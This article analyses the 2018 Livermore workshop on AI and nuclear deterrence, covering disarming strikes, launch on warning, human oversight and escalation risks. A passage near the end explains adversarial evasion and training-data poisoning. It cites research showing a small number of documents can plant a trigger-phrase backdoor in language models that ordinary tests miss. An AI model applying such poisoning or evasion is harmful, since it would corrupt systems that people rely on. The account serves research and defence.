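# The 2018 Livermore workshop on artificial intelligence, nuclear deterrence and strategic stability

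## The workshop and its background

"Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence" was a workshop on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear deterrence, held in California on 20 and 21 September 2018. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, ran it with Technology for Global Security, a nonprofit group. The main record is a short summary with the same title by Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018). They wrote that the central question was whether advances in AI were reason enough for the US government to change its approach to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability.

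The Center dates from 1996. It aims to connect scientists and engineers with the people who make national security policy, and deterrence is one of its main subjects. Technology for Global Security came to the question from the technology industry. In February 2017 it held a panel at a law firm in Palo Alto on how much of the talk about AI was hyperbole, and that May the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted a second event on AI's effects on society. The Institute for Security and Technology now presents the whole project as its own, both in *AI and International Security*, an archive page, and in its overview *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024). On its web page for the summary, the Institute put its own name where the 2018 document has Technology for Global Security.

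Loss (2018), in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, a reading list for the participants, asked whether the United States would have to rethink deterrence "by the end of the next decade" (about 2030). The summary gives no such date. The organisers instead asked participants to separate near-term from distant effects, and real from exaggerated dangers. They took a broad view of AI, which covered machines that act on their own, software that helps people decide or runs simulations, and tools for sifting very large amounts of data. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, described most of the AI then in use as mainly pattern-recognition software, good at finding rare items in large amounts of data provided that someone knew what to look for.

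### Deterrence and stability

Deterring an enemy means persuading it not to attack by threatening harm that would outweigh anything it could gain. With nuclear weapons, the threat is retaliation. In a chapter of *Strategic Stability* (2013), edited by Colby and Gerson, Michael Gerson recounts how two books from 1946 ассessed this idea. Bernard Brodie argued that no victory would be worth having if the victim could strike back in kind. William Borden argued, in effect, that the victim might not be able to, because a sensible attacker would begin with a surprise strike on the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

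In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, but American officials still feared a surprise attack, because weapons do not deter an enemy that can destroy them before launch. In 1957 a government panel, the Gaither Committee, concluded that deterrence depended on a retaliatory force that could survive an attack designed to destroy it, and that the American force could not be counted on to do so. Strategists use the term second-strike capability for the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. A disarming first strike is meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. To make such a strike impossible, the United States kept some bombers always in the air, spread quick-launching missiles among hardened underground silos, and put others on submarines.

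When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can start a nuclear war without suffering nuclear retaliation. This is called mutual assured destruction, and under it each side is safer when its enemy's weapons are safe from attack. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the theory, recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces the United States could not destroy. McNamara reasoned that Moscow would consider attacking only if it thought itself vulnerable. Missile defences can also be dangerous, because defences too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a disarming strike, and so make that strike more attractive.

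The word "stability" came from physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers from a disturbance. In 1960 Schelling explained how a nuclear balance could break down even when neither side wanted war. Suppose that in a crisis each government could destroy much of the other's arsenal by firing first, and one begins to worry that the other will. The other can see this worry and knows that a worried government may fire early, so it has reason to fire even earlier. Each step is reasonable, and the two may go to war only because they fear each other.

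For the workshop, Gasser and colleagues adopted a Cold War definition of strategic stability, in which neither side feels pressure to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively and neither believes that the other is likely to gain a first-strike advantage by modernising its forces. Stability can therefore fail in two ways. Crisis instability is pressure to strike or escalate first during a confrontation. Arms-race instability develops more slowly. A government builds weapons because a rival may be gaining an advantage, the rival responds to the build-up, and both end up more frightened.

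### How much should the term cover?

The term "strategic stability" has never had an agreed meaning. Acton (2013) describes three uses of it in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, a chapter that Loss put on the reading list for the opening panel. He took the classification from Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START arms-control talks. In the narrowest use, the term means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Others use it to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, and some use it to mean peaceful and harmonious relations in general.

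Acton argued for a definition narrower than all of these. He considered deterrence between two countries stable when neither has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Force posture includes what weapons a country has, where it keeps them, how ready they are and whether it fires them. Acton saw crisis instability and arms-race instability as the same phenomenon on two timescales. Within minutes, this fear could lead a government to launch its weapons. Within hours, it could lead to an alert, such as the one China's defence minister Lin Biao ordered in October 1969 when he expected a Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, it could lead a government to move missiles. Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike.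 Over years, the same fear could lead a government to build up its arsenal.

Defining strategic stability by the fear of a nuclear first strike leaves out other reasons for using nuclear weapons first. A country that is losing a conventional war, for example, might use them without any fear of a nuclear attack. The reasons are kept separate because they have different remedies. Fear of a first strike calls for forces that are harder to hit, better warning and reliable communication between leaders, while a weak country's dependence on nuclear threats calls for something to correct the conventional imbalance. The remedies can also conflict. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike, because they think the worry discourages aggression, and they accept some extra risk of pre-emption. If "stability" meant whatever lowers the risk of nuclear war, it would be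 hard to state what these strategists and their critics disagree about.

Critics of the concept say that wars come from politics and that the characteristics of missiles seldom decide them. Acton grants this, but the theory claims only that once relations are at breaking point, for whatever reason, it is better if nobody feels pushed to shoot first. The historical record is the basis for a more awkward objection. Gavin (2026) argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the United States often wanted something other than stability. It had promised to defend West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, against much larger conventional forces, and that promise relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. Schelling was working on arms control in this period, but in July 1961 he also sent President Kennedy a memo recommending that any nuclear use over Berlin should serve to raise the risk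 for the Soviets rather than to destroy targets. Gavin's history is a good reason to doubt that stability was ever the only aim of American policy. It is a weaker objection to Acton's definition, which is meant to help people see when stability conflicts with other aims.

The choice of definition matters a good deal for AI. Acton's covers a narrow range of motives but a fairly wide range of weapons, including conventional missiles that could destroy nuclear forces and defences that could intercept any surviving missiles. An AI system that helps to find missile launchers would count even if it had no connection to a nuclear weapon, but a campaign of faked news would count only if it made a government fear a nuclear attack or change its forces in response. The workshop used the term more loosely. Gasser and colleagues acknowledged "considerable debate" about what strategic stability means and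 whether it is still useful, and their summary also applies the word to regional conventional balances and the effects of propaganda. It is not always clear which kind of stability participants meant when they called a technology destabilising.

### How the workshop ran

The organisers divided the two days into five panels, and gave each a set of questions:

1. "Revisiting Strategic Stability and Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence" was meant to give people from different professions a shared vocabulary, and asked which parts of AI bear on deterrence at all.
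2. "Comparing AI Adoption and Integration Across Countries" dealt mainly with Russia and China, and asked whether there was an AI arms race and what winning one would involve.
3. "Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence Across Domains" took up the links between nuclear forces and the other places where armed forces now compete, including space and computer networks.
4. "Operationalizing Automation and Artificial Intelligence for the Battlefield" asked whether small advantages in combat could add up to strategic effects.
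5. "Ensuring Strategic Stability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" returned to the opening questions and to what the United States should do.

Policymakers, scholars, technical experts and representatives of private companies took part. The summary does not give their names or number. *Multi-Domain Strategic Competition* (Durkalec, Gasser and Shykov, 2019) does give a figure for another of the Center's workshops that autumn, reporting that about 80 people attended the November meeting on deterrence. According to a footnote in the summary, its contents are the personal views of individual participants, and readers should not attribute them to the organisers or the US government.

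The record describes panel discussions. It contains no scripted scenarios and no wargame, an exercise in which players act as leaders and commanders in an unfolding crisis. The apparent scenarios in the summary are arguments participants made in conversation, for example that if one country had a certain capability, another would fear it and might respond. The workshop is therefore evidence of what experts expect others to choose, whereas a wargame at least lets researchers watch what people choose under some pressure.

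### The documents

The collaboration produced several publications that are easy to confuse. The first event in the series was a roundtable on 29 June 2018 for academics, research scientists, investors, civil society groups and industry. The consensus there was that AI was not ready for military use. Technology for Global Security's *Roundtable Discussion* (2018), the record of that day, appeared on 28 November without named authors. A companion paper, *AI and Human Decision-Making* (2018), came out on the same date, also under only the two organisations' names. It drew on small workshops and conversations with AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

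Two documents deal with the September workshop itself. Rafael Loss compiled the annotated bibliography, which sets out readings and questions for each panel. Paige Gasser, Loss and Andrew Reddie wrote the summary, the only one of these publications devoted to what people said on those two days.

On 13 February 2019 the two hosts released a joint report, *AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability*, which developed questions and arguments from the June and September meetings and also has no named authors. In March the Center published the paper by Zachary Davis, a senior fellow there. Davis also taught at the Naval Postgraduate School and had worked on intelligence and weapons proliferation for several parts of the US government. He wrote that the paper drew on ideas developed for the workshop, and referred readers to the separate summary for an account of the meeting. He said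 it aimed to frame large questions and offer first-order arguments about them. A revised version appeared in October 2019 in *PRISM*, a National Defense University journal, with a note that it drew on the February joint report.

An opinion in Davis's paper is Davis's own, and it may or may not have been common among the workshop's participants. When the joint report, the March paper and the *PRISM* article agree, their agreement does not count as three independent confirmations. Davis's paper and the Institute's page for the joint report open with almost the same sentence.

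### What kind of evidence this is

Gasser and colleagues wrote that "direct evidence is in short supply" on the strategic effects of AI. No two nuclear powers had yet faced each other in a crisis with AI playing an important part on either side, so participants had to reason from the Cold War. The summary leaves open which Cold War lessons still apply when there are more than two rivals and they also compete in space and cyberspace. Even the Cold War evidence is incomplete. Acton showed that fear of an enemy's first strike has changed how countries arm and deploy, but this fear has never led to nuclear use. Analysts of that period could at least use the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles to calculate how a nuclear exchange might go, though their models left out panic, bad advice and misunderstanding. The summary contains no such calculation for AI.

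The document is still useful because it shows which dangers people with professional knowledge took seriously in the autumn of 2018, how they thought those dangers might arise, and where they disagreed, most visibly over whether AI was already changing the military balance or was mostly hype. It cannot be used to estimate the probability of any outcome they described, and it is weak evidence about what a president or a general would do, since it records other people's expectations. It also gives little idea of how many participants held a given view, usually referring only to "some participants" or "several experts". Without a list of who attended, readers cannot check whether the organisers had invited a balanced group. Some of the firmest statements are unattributed, so readers cannot tell whether the whole room agreed on them or the three authors were giving their own judgement.

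## September 2018: AI competition and the fear of a disarming strike

Competition in AI could make nuclear powers less secure even before anyone gained a usable advantage from it. Gasser and colleagues compared this competition to the arms-race instability of the Cold War, because each government competes harder out of fear of what its rivals may be gaining. They treated crisis instability as a longer-term problem, which would arise if one country gained a real advantage and used it in a confrontation to force an enemy to choose between escalating and losing.

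### Russia, China and private companies

The second panel compared Russia and China. Participants cited Vladimir Putin's September 2017 statement that whoever succeeds in AI "will become the ruler of the world". They said Russia had created a series of research centres linked to its Ministry of Defence, and that the Foundation for Advanced Studies was shaping work on image and speech recognition, robotics and the control of autonomous weapons. Russia had tested some of its newer systems, including unmanned vehicles and electronic warfare, in Syria and in its Vostok 2018 exercises. Participants thought Russia was weakened by its lack of a start-up culture and its continued dependence on Western technology, but had an advantage in collecting data and in corrupting the data its adversaries use to train AI.

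China was investing far more heavily. Participants described its programme as an answer to the "third offset", a US strategy from President Obama's second term that relied on AI and other new technologies to preserve an American military lead. China meant to counter that strategy with quantum computing, very fast manoeuvring missiles, better command networks and AI. The state put money into technology firms and promoted a "national team" of favoured companies. Its main obstacle was a shortage of talent, which it tried to overcome by partnering with multinational corporations and bringing home Chinese nationals who had studied abroad.

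Participants thought that governments with more control over their technology sectors might find it easier to put AI to military use. The United States depended on private companies that were eager to sell to governments around the world. Davis pointed out that many countries would use the same experts, firms and supply chains. He cited Google, which he said had accommodated Chinese censorship while opposing work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. He still concluded that the United States had little choice but to rely on such companies.

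Participants disagreed about whether any of this amounted to an arms race. Some said one had already begun, though it looked very different from a nuclear arms race. Others answered that people had exaggerated AI's consequences for international security and that the technology was not ready. Loss had put both views on the reading list. The journalist Tom Simonite likened the competition to earlier ones over nuclear bombs and precision weapons, while Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, argued that the comparison oversimplified the competition. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, thought AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than like any particular weapon.

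The summary concludes, with something from each side, that an arms race has begun but that AI is best seen as a technology that improves other technologies. The two claims are compatible, and they suggest why the rivalry might be hard to calm. During the Cold War each superpower could count the other's missiles, but a government has no similarly simple way to measure a rival's progress in military AI.

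### The $300 billion claim

Gasser and colleagues wrote that in 2018 China "announced that it is spending $300 billion on AI technologies". They gave no source for the figure and did not say what period it covered or whether it meant government spending, private investment or something else.

Published estimates are far lower. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put China's public investment in AI research and development at a few billion dollars in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence in that estimate, but were more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year. Using a broader measure, CNAS (2019), a Washington research group, judged that national and local governments were spending tens of billions of dollars in total to carry out China's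 AI plans. It noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion. About twenty such commitments would total $300 billion.

Some of the largest official numbers from the period were targets for the value of China's AI industry, not spending. The South China Morning Post's *Here’s what China is doing to boost its artificial intelligence capabilities* reported that China's 2017 plan aimed for 150 billion yuan in core AI and 1 trillion in related industries by 2020, rising to 400 billion and 5 trillion by 2025. Such targets are easily mistaken for budgets, but none of them equals $300 billion either. It remains unknown what that figure referred to, so it should not be used as a measure of Chinese spending. Comparisons are difficult even with documented figures. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence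 R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues knew of no persuasive discussion of whether announced Chinese spending could be credibly compared with American spending.

The error matters because participants expected misperceptions in Washington, Moscow and Beijing to play a central part in any future arms race, and an inflated estimate of a rival's budget is one such misperception.

### How a disarming strike might become possible

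The more serious worry was that AI might help one country carry out a disarming strike on another. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argued that hardened silos, one of the ways countries protect their missiles, had lost much of their value. Their paper, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, is a short version of an article on the reading list. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and they put the chance at about 90 per cent by 2017. The improvement came from better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's own position. Lieber and Press list AI only as one of several advances that add to the danger.

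Countries that cannot rely on silos can hide their missiles on submarines, trucks or trains. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, which produce far more data than people can examine. AI could search this data quickly enough to identify a launcher before it moves. The military calls collecting and analysing such information intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an earlier American project, from the late 1980s, that tried to use the AI of the day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers.

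An attacker that has found a launcher must still hit it. Workshop participants thought that AI-aided ISR might let an advanced power do this with conventional weapons. That would matter politically, because threats of conventional attack are much more believable than nuclear ones. Hitting a launcher is very hard even if the attacker knows exactly where it was a few minutes ago, because it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn reported a model from the RAND Corporation, where they worked, that estimated how many weapons an attacker would need for each launcher. With a flight time of ten minutes, it would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby. Conventional weapons became practical only at very close range, with flight times of a few minutes.

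Better image recognition alone therefore cannot make a disarming strike possible. The attacker would also need to station weapons close to the launchers, where the other side would probably notice them, and it might have only minutes to attack. Geist and Lohn thought such deployments could convince the threatened country that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

Participants also thought that AI might improve missile defence enough to stop the few missiles left after a first strike. Gasser and colleagues wrote that a country facing both dangers would be "well-advised" to build up its own defences, rely more heavily on mobile launchers and adopt launch on warning. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before anything has landed.

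Launch on warning protects missiles from destruction on the ground, but it makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. A government can discover such a mistake by waiting to see whether warheads land, but launch on warning gives its leaders only the minutes before the supposed impact, and in a crisis they may already half expect an attack.

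Russia had begun to respond in some of these ways, though it had not simply added more mobile launchers. According to Geist and Lohn, it had planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It seems to have changed its plans because it worried that the United States could find the mobile missiles. It was investing in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and its leaders appeared to be moving towards launching during an attack rather than trying to survive one. Russia was also developing a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a very large warhead across an ocean and steer itself around American defences. This supports the claim that fear of a disarming strike changes what countries build, but much of Russia's fear came from American weapons and missile defences that depended little on AI.

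### Why belief could be enough

A country can act as though its nuclear forces are vulnerable even when they are not, because its leaders cannot inspect an enemy's targeting software. If they overestimate the software, they waste money and keep their forces on a higher alert than necessary, but if they underestimate it, they may lose their ability to retaliate. Cautious planners will therefore assume that a doubtful system works. The enemy cannot easily reassure them, because proving the system's limits would also show them how to evade it.

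Geist and Lohn suggested that an AI system for finding missile launchers might be more dangerous if it nearly works than if it does. Its owner could use uncertainty about whether it works to extract concessions in a crisis, without ever testing it. They based their paper on three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, where experts disagreed even about whether AI could find the launchers. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could, while another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought countries would always be able to fool the software. A threatened country that believes this too may stop worrying, so AI's effect on stability would depend on how confident each side is that it can fool the other's software.

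Lora Saalman, who studies China's nuclear forces, added evidence about how one threatened country saw the problem. Her 2018 article, *Fear of False Negatives*, drew on 904 technical writings in Chinese, according to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026). A false negative is a real attack that the sensors miss. Loss summarised her finding that Chinese analysts worried much more than American ones about failing to detect a stealthy precision strike. They were interested in more automated systems, and there were reports of internal discussions about launch on warning. Saalman worried that measures to prevent a missed attack could make a false alarm more likely. Her sources show what Chinese specialists wrote about, which is better evidence of Chinese fears than American guesses are, but technical authors do not decide when China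 would launch its missiles.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows how a strike could be very effective and still leave both sides afraid. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and an attack has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least one arrives if defences stop half the survivors |
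|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | more than 99.9% | about 99% |
| 99% | 1 | about 63% | about 39% |

The 63 per cent is the chance that at least one of the 100 missiles survives the attack, or 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. With defences included, each missile has a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving the strike and getting through, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying every missile without help from defences, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each one.

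In practice, failures would be correlated, because a single trick that fooled the attacker's software might save dozens of missiles at once. If an attack on 100 missiles had a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none, the average number of survivors would still be one, but the attacker would risk retaliation with all 100.

The two governments would also interpret the same result differently. A 39 per cent chance that at least one nuclear weapon will reach its territory gives the attacker a strong reason not to attack. But the threatened country faces a 61 per cent chance of being unable to retaliate at all, and may not want to rely on its enemy to act sensibly.

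### The case against alarm

Participants thought it premature to expect a successful disarming strike, and Gasser and colleagues reported that none of the near-term uses of AI changed the basic logic of deterrence. But participants worried that some of these uses could provoke countermeasures that made a crisis harder to manage.

Davis agreed that the logic had not changed. He argued that slightly better odds of destroying all but a few of an enemy's weapons would still leave the attacker exposed to catastrophe and would not settle what happened after such a war. This argument, which the calculation above supports, is a strong reason to doubt that a sane government would strike. It is less reassuring about what the threatened government would do. Davis himself thought that even a theoretical ability to carry out a disarming strike was certain to provoke countermeasures. He also recalled that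 before Pearl Harbor, the United States knew Japan could send a force across the Pacific but misjudged the risks Japan was willing to take.

Davis was more hopeful about regional conflicts. Russia and China had built missiles and other systems to keep American forces at a distance in Europe and Asia. Davis expected AI-aided ISR to affect regional stability within five to ten years, and at first to help the United States and its allies find and defeat these systems. If Russia and China then had less hope of winning a quick conventional war, they would have less reason to start one. But Davis acknowledged that a country facing a humiliating conventional defeat might use nuclear weapons rather than accept it. Geist and Lohn also noted that technology meant for tracking a small nuclear power's launchers could look to Russia and China like an early version of something that would threaten their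 own.

Davis also argued that competition in AI could itself be stabilising, because Russia and China would eventually have comparable systems, no country would keep its lead for long, and a balance of power would survive. Whether such a balance is stable depends on which capabilities both sides improve. Neither gains much from attacking if both become better at protecting their nuclear forces or defending their allies. But if both become better at destroying the other's missiles, each has a reason to fire first even though they are equal, as Schelling described in 1960. Geist and Lohn also thought that better intelligence could calm a rivalry, but only if both sides had equal access to it and neither had aggressive intentions.

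The writers on the reading list had similar fears but favoured different policies. Lieber and Press warned against further cuts in nuclear weapons, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. In the illustration above, if the country had 20 missiles instead of 100, and a strike had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one would survive would be only 18 per cent. Lieber and Press also thought that the ability to destroy enemy missiles could help the United States to deter or limit a war, though it might also cause an arms race. Geist and Lohn thought arms control might be useful. An attacker would need weapons near the launchers, so the two sides could agree to keep such weapons at a distance and check that they did. The disagreement is partly about whether the United States should want its rivals to feel vulnerable.

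The workshop's participants had access to all of this in advance, and Davis cited both works in his paper. The similarity between the two works' first-strike arguments and the workshop's is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Launch authority and arms control

Participants thought it highly unlikely that leaders would knowingly let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because democratic and autocratic leaders alike would want to keep that decision for themselves. The main historical precedent mostly supports this view. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would fire its surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the political leadership. It seems to have chosen a version called Perimetr instead, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field but still require a person to act.

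The word "knowingly" leaves room for less obvious kinds of influence. An AI system that cannot launch weapons may still influence a president by reporting an attack or recommending a response. Some participants at the RAND workshops could not imagine leaders accepting such advice about nuclear war, while others easily could, and opinion seemed to divide by age. Geist and Lohn expected that commanders who had seen a system win military exercises would come to trust it as much as their human advisers, whether or not it deserved that trust.

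The Livermore participants were also pessimistic about controlling AI by treaty. They thought AI might help inspectors check compliance with other agreements, but verifying limits on AI itself would be nearly impossible because most of the technology has both civilian and military uses. An inspector could not easily tell whether software that recognises trucks was meant to monitor traffic or to find missile launchers. Most of the experts at RAND's final workshop were sceptical too, but participants in the series had identified things that would be easier to monitor than software, including the sensors a targeting system needs and perhaps the few factories that make advanced chips. The Livermore participants agreed that the United States, Russia and China should take up the dangers of AI in future talks on strategic stability.

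## September 2018: unreliable AI, faster battle and escalation

A local battle could also escalate into a nuclear crisis without anyone planning a disarming strike. Whether AI made this more likely depended partly on how well it worked, and participants at the June 2018 roundtable had already agreed that it was not "ready for primetime". According to Technology for Global Security, one reason was that AI's skills were narrow. A system that did well at one task could do far worse if the task changed slightly, as often happens in war.

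AI's reasoning was also opaque, which is known as the black-box problem. A commander who asks a system where the enemy is but cannot see how it reached its answer has little basis for trusting or rejecting that answer. After a mistake, investigators would struggle to work out how the person and the machine had reached the decision together.

Participants also worried about data. The systems they had in mind learned from very large numbers of examples that people had labelled with the right answer. The armed forces had plenty of data but too few labelled examples, and there were few past policy decisions to learn from. Participants saw no way to express in numbers some of the abstract ideas behind high-level military decisions.

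The September participants' dispute over an arms race was partly about the same question. The sceptics warned that using AI in lethal weapons was premature. Gasser and colleagues wrote that AI was already useful for logistics, simulation and recognising objects, and that there was "little doubt" AI-guided vehicles would change warfare. The sceptics objected mainly to trusting AI with weapons, not to using it to sort drone footage, so the two camps disagreed less than these statements suggest.

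Governments might use AI despite its faults. The June participants expected money and political power to outweigh ethical doubts. In September, participants noted that the United States had kept AI apart from systems that use physical force, but that other countries might show less restraint.

### From the battlefield to a nuclear crisis

The fourth panel discussed how AI might change combat. If AI can analyse sensor data and pass targets to weapons within moments, the side that acts on its data first gains an advantage, so each side tries to speed up. People then have less time to check a target or ask for advice. A mistaken strike or surprise attack brings a quick, possibly automatic reply, and a local fight spreads. Gasser and colleagues wrote that escalation at the tactical level "could easily become strategic".

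They did not explain that last step in much detail. Davis described one way it could happen. The targets that might tempt an AI-aided attacker included early-warning radars and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and a country that lost these in a conventional battle might think a nuclear attack was coming.

The summary cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, as an example of an accident with lasting political effects. AI had no part in it. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) told Congress that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. An intelligence officer had located the headquarters from its street address using a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions.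 Military and intelligence databases still listed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away. Nobody questioned the navigation method at any of the three CIA meetings held to review the target.

One officer had doubts and, three days before the bombing, telephoned the military task force in Naples to say that the supply agency was probably a block away. The officer called again on the day of the attack, but the aircraft was already on its way. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing would not accept Washington's apology.

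The bombing shows how a bad estimate can pass for a fact once several offices have relied on it. It also shows that extra time helps only if a person with doubts can reach somebody with the power to stop the attack. It is weaker evidence that such mistakes lead to escalation, because China did not respond with force. But China was not fighting the United States in 1999, and in a war between two nuclear powers, the victim of a similar mistake would have more reason to think it deliberate.

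### The person in the loop

An obvious safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. Participants discussed Project Maven and warned against removing this person to gain speed. But approval takes time, and armed forces want AI largely for its speed. If a system can find a target and aim a weapon in 10 seconds, and an officer needs two minutes to check the target, an enemy that skipped the check could act 13 times as fast. Both sides might prefer to keep the check, but each would have a reason to shorten it.

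Davis also expected many AI systems to operate in the same battle, each with its own chain of command. The people in charge would come from different services, agencies and allied countries, so it could be unclear who had the authority to stop an attack.

A rule requiring human approval may not ensure that the person exercises much judgement, even when their authority is clear. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of looking for other information and checking it. US Army investigators found that this bias contributed to accidents in the Iraq War in 2003, when operators of Patriot air-defence missiles fired on friendly aircraft. Johnson concluded that keeping a human in the loop does not appear to eliminate the bias, although people who had been taught about it made fewer errors of certain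 kinds.

### Two ways to attack AI

An enemy might also deliberately cause mistakes. Gasser and colleagues used the term "data pollution" for altering data so that neither a person nor a neural network would recognise the change. This description conflates two attacks that the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls evasion, which alters the input to a trained system, and poisoning, which corrupts the data used to train it.

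Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues demonstrated evasion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network give that label. People could hardly see the changes, but in one set of examples the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The summary's wording is therefore misleading, because the purpose of the attack is to change the network's answer.

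Random noise is much less effective than deliberate alteration. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51 per cent correctly. It classified none of the deliberately altered digits correctly, though those had changed far less. An attacker might not need a copy of the enemy's software, because digits altered to fool one network also fooled others 2 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the networks. The weakness has persisted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) deals with it in a type of network widely used on images.

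Poisoning has to happen earlier, perhaps years before a war. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how an attacker could design training examples that made an older type of classifier commit more errors. Using a very large set of training data may not dilute such an attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 corrupted documents were enough to poison language models of all four sizes tested, even though these documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The poisoned models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally, so ordinary tests could miss the problem. Armed forces that train AI on data from many sources face a similar risk, although the models tested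 were not military systems.

The effect on stability depends on what the software does. Fooling a system that searches for missile launchers could be stabilising, but fooling one that picks targets in a conventional battle could lead to the kind of mistake participants feared. NIST warns that the defences against both attacks have not been proven secure. Developers adopt them because they appear to work, but a new attack may defeat them.

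### Davis on speed

In 2019 Davis argued that speed could be dangerous even without mistakes, and used the Cuban missile crisis as an example. On 19 October 1962, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, urged President Kennedy to attack at once. Diplomacy ended the crisis about ten days later. Davis feared that AI could speed up a battle until there was no time for diplomacy, especially because the systems then planned for the battlefield would not take negotiations into account.

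The transcript in Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001) strengthens the example. LeMay argued for haste, saying that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods. Delay gave American officials the few extra days they needed to learn that the missiles were too big to move into dense woods. LeMay also expected no Soviet reprisal if the United States stood firm over Berlin. Kennedy thought the Soviets might seize the city, which would leave him no choice but to use nuclear weapons.

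But LeMay's advice did not force Kennedy to hurry. AI would remove leaders' freedom to wait only if they had delegated the decision or believed that waiting would be disastrous. Quick analysis can also give leaders more time. By 19 October, American analysts had estimated from aerial photographs that the longer-range missiles would not be ready for six to eight weeks.

### Prediction, interaction and cyberattack

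Davis also wrote that machine learning could not predict elections, sports results or international conflicts reliably enough for decisions about war. Even a 90 per cent success rate could mislead leaders. Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 suspicious events, of which 10 are real preparations for an attack, and is right 90 per cent of the time about both real and harmless events. It would detect nine of the real ones but also raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. To make half of the alarms real, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Davis was judging the technology of 2019, but rare events would remain difficult to predict even if forecasting became much better.

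Davis also worried that AI systems might interact in unforeseen ways. Different agencies and contractors were building them for separate purposes, with no overall way to connect them. The systems would also encounter enemy systems that their designers had been unable to test them against. For example, two defensive systems might each treat the other's precautions as signs of attack. Davis gave no actual case of this, so his concern is more a reason for testing than a forecast.

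Davis's warning about cyberattacks is easier to connect to nuclear use. Leaders receive warning and give nuclear orders through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. If an AI-aided cyberattack threatened to disable these systems, leaders might fear losing the ability to order retaliation even though their missiles were intact. Davis called this a "use it or lose it" situation. Leaders might also be unable to tell whether an intruder was only spying or preparing to cut communications.

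### False information

In the final panel, some participants warned that AI-supported bots and fake news could inflame the public during a confrontation, and that leaders might respond to that anger or believe the false stories themselves. They thought the danger was greatest where public opinion has political power, and noted that India and Pakistan could face the same manipulation as the larger nuclear powers. Davis also mentioned deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, and pointed out that propaganda could pacify the public as well as enrage it.

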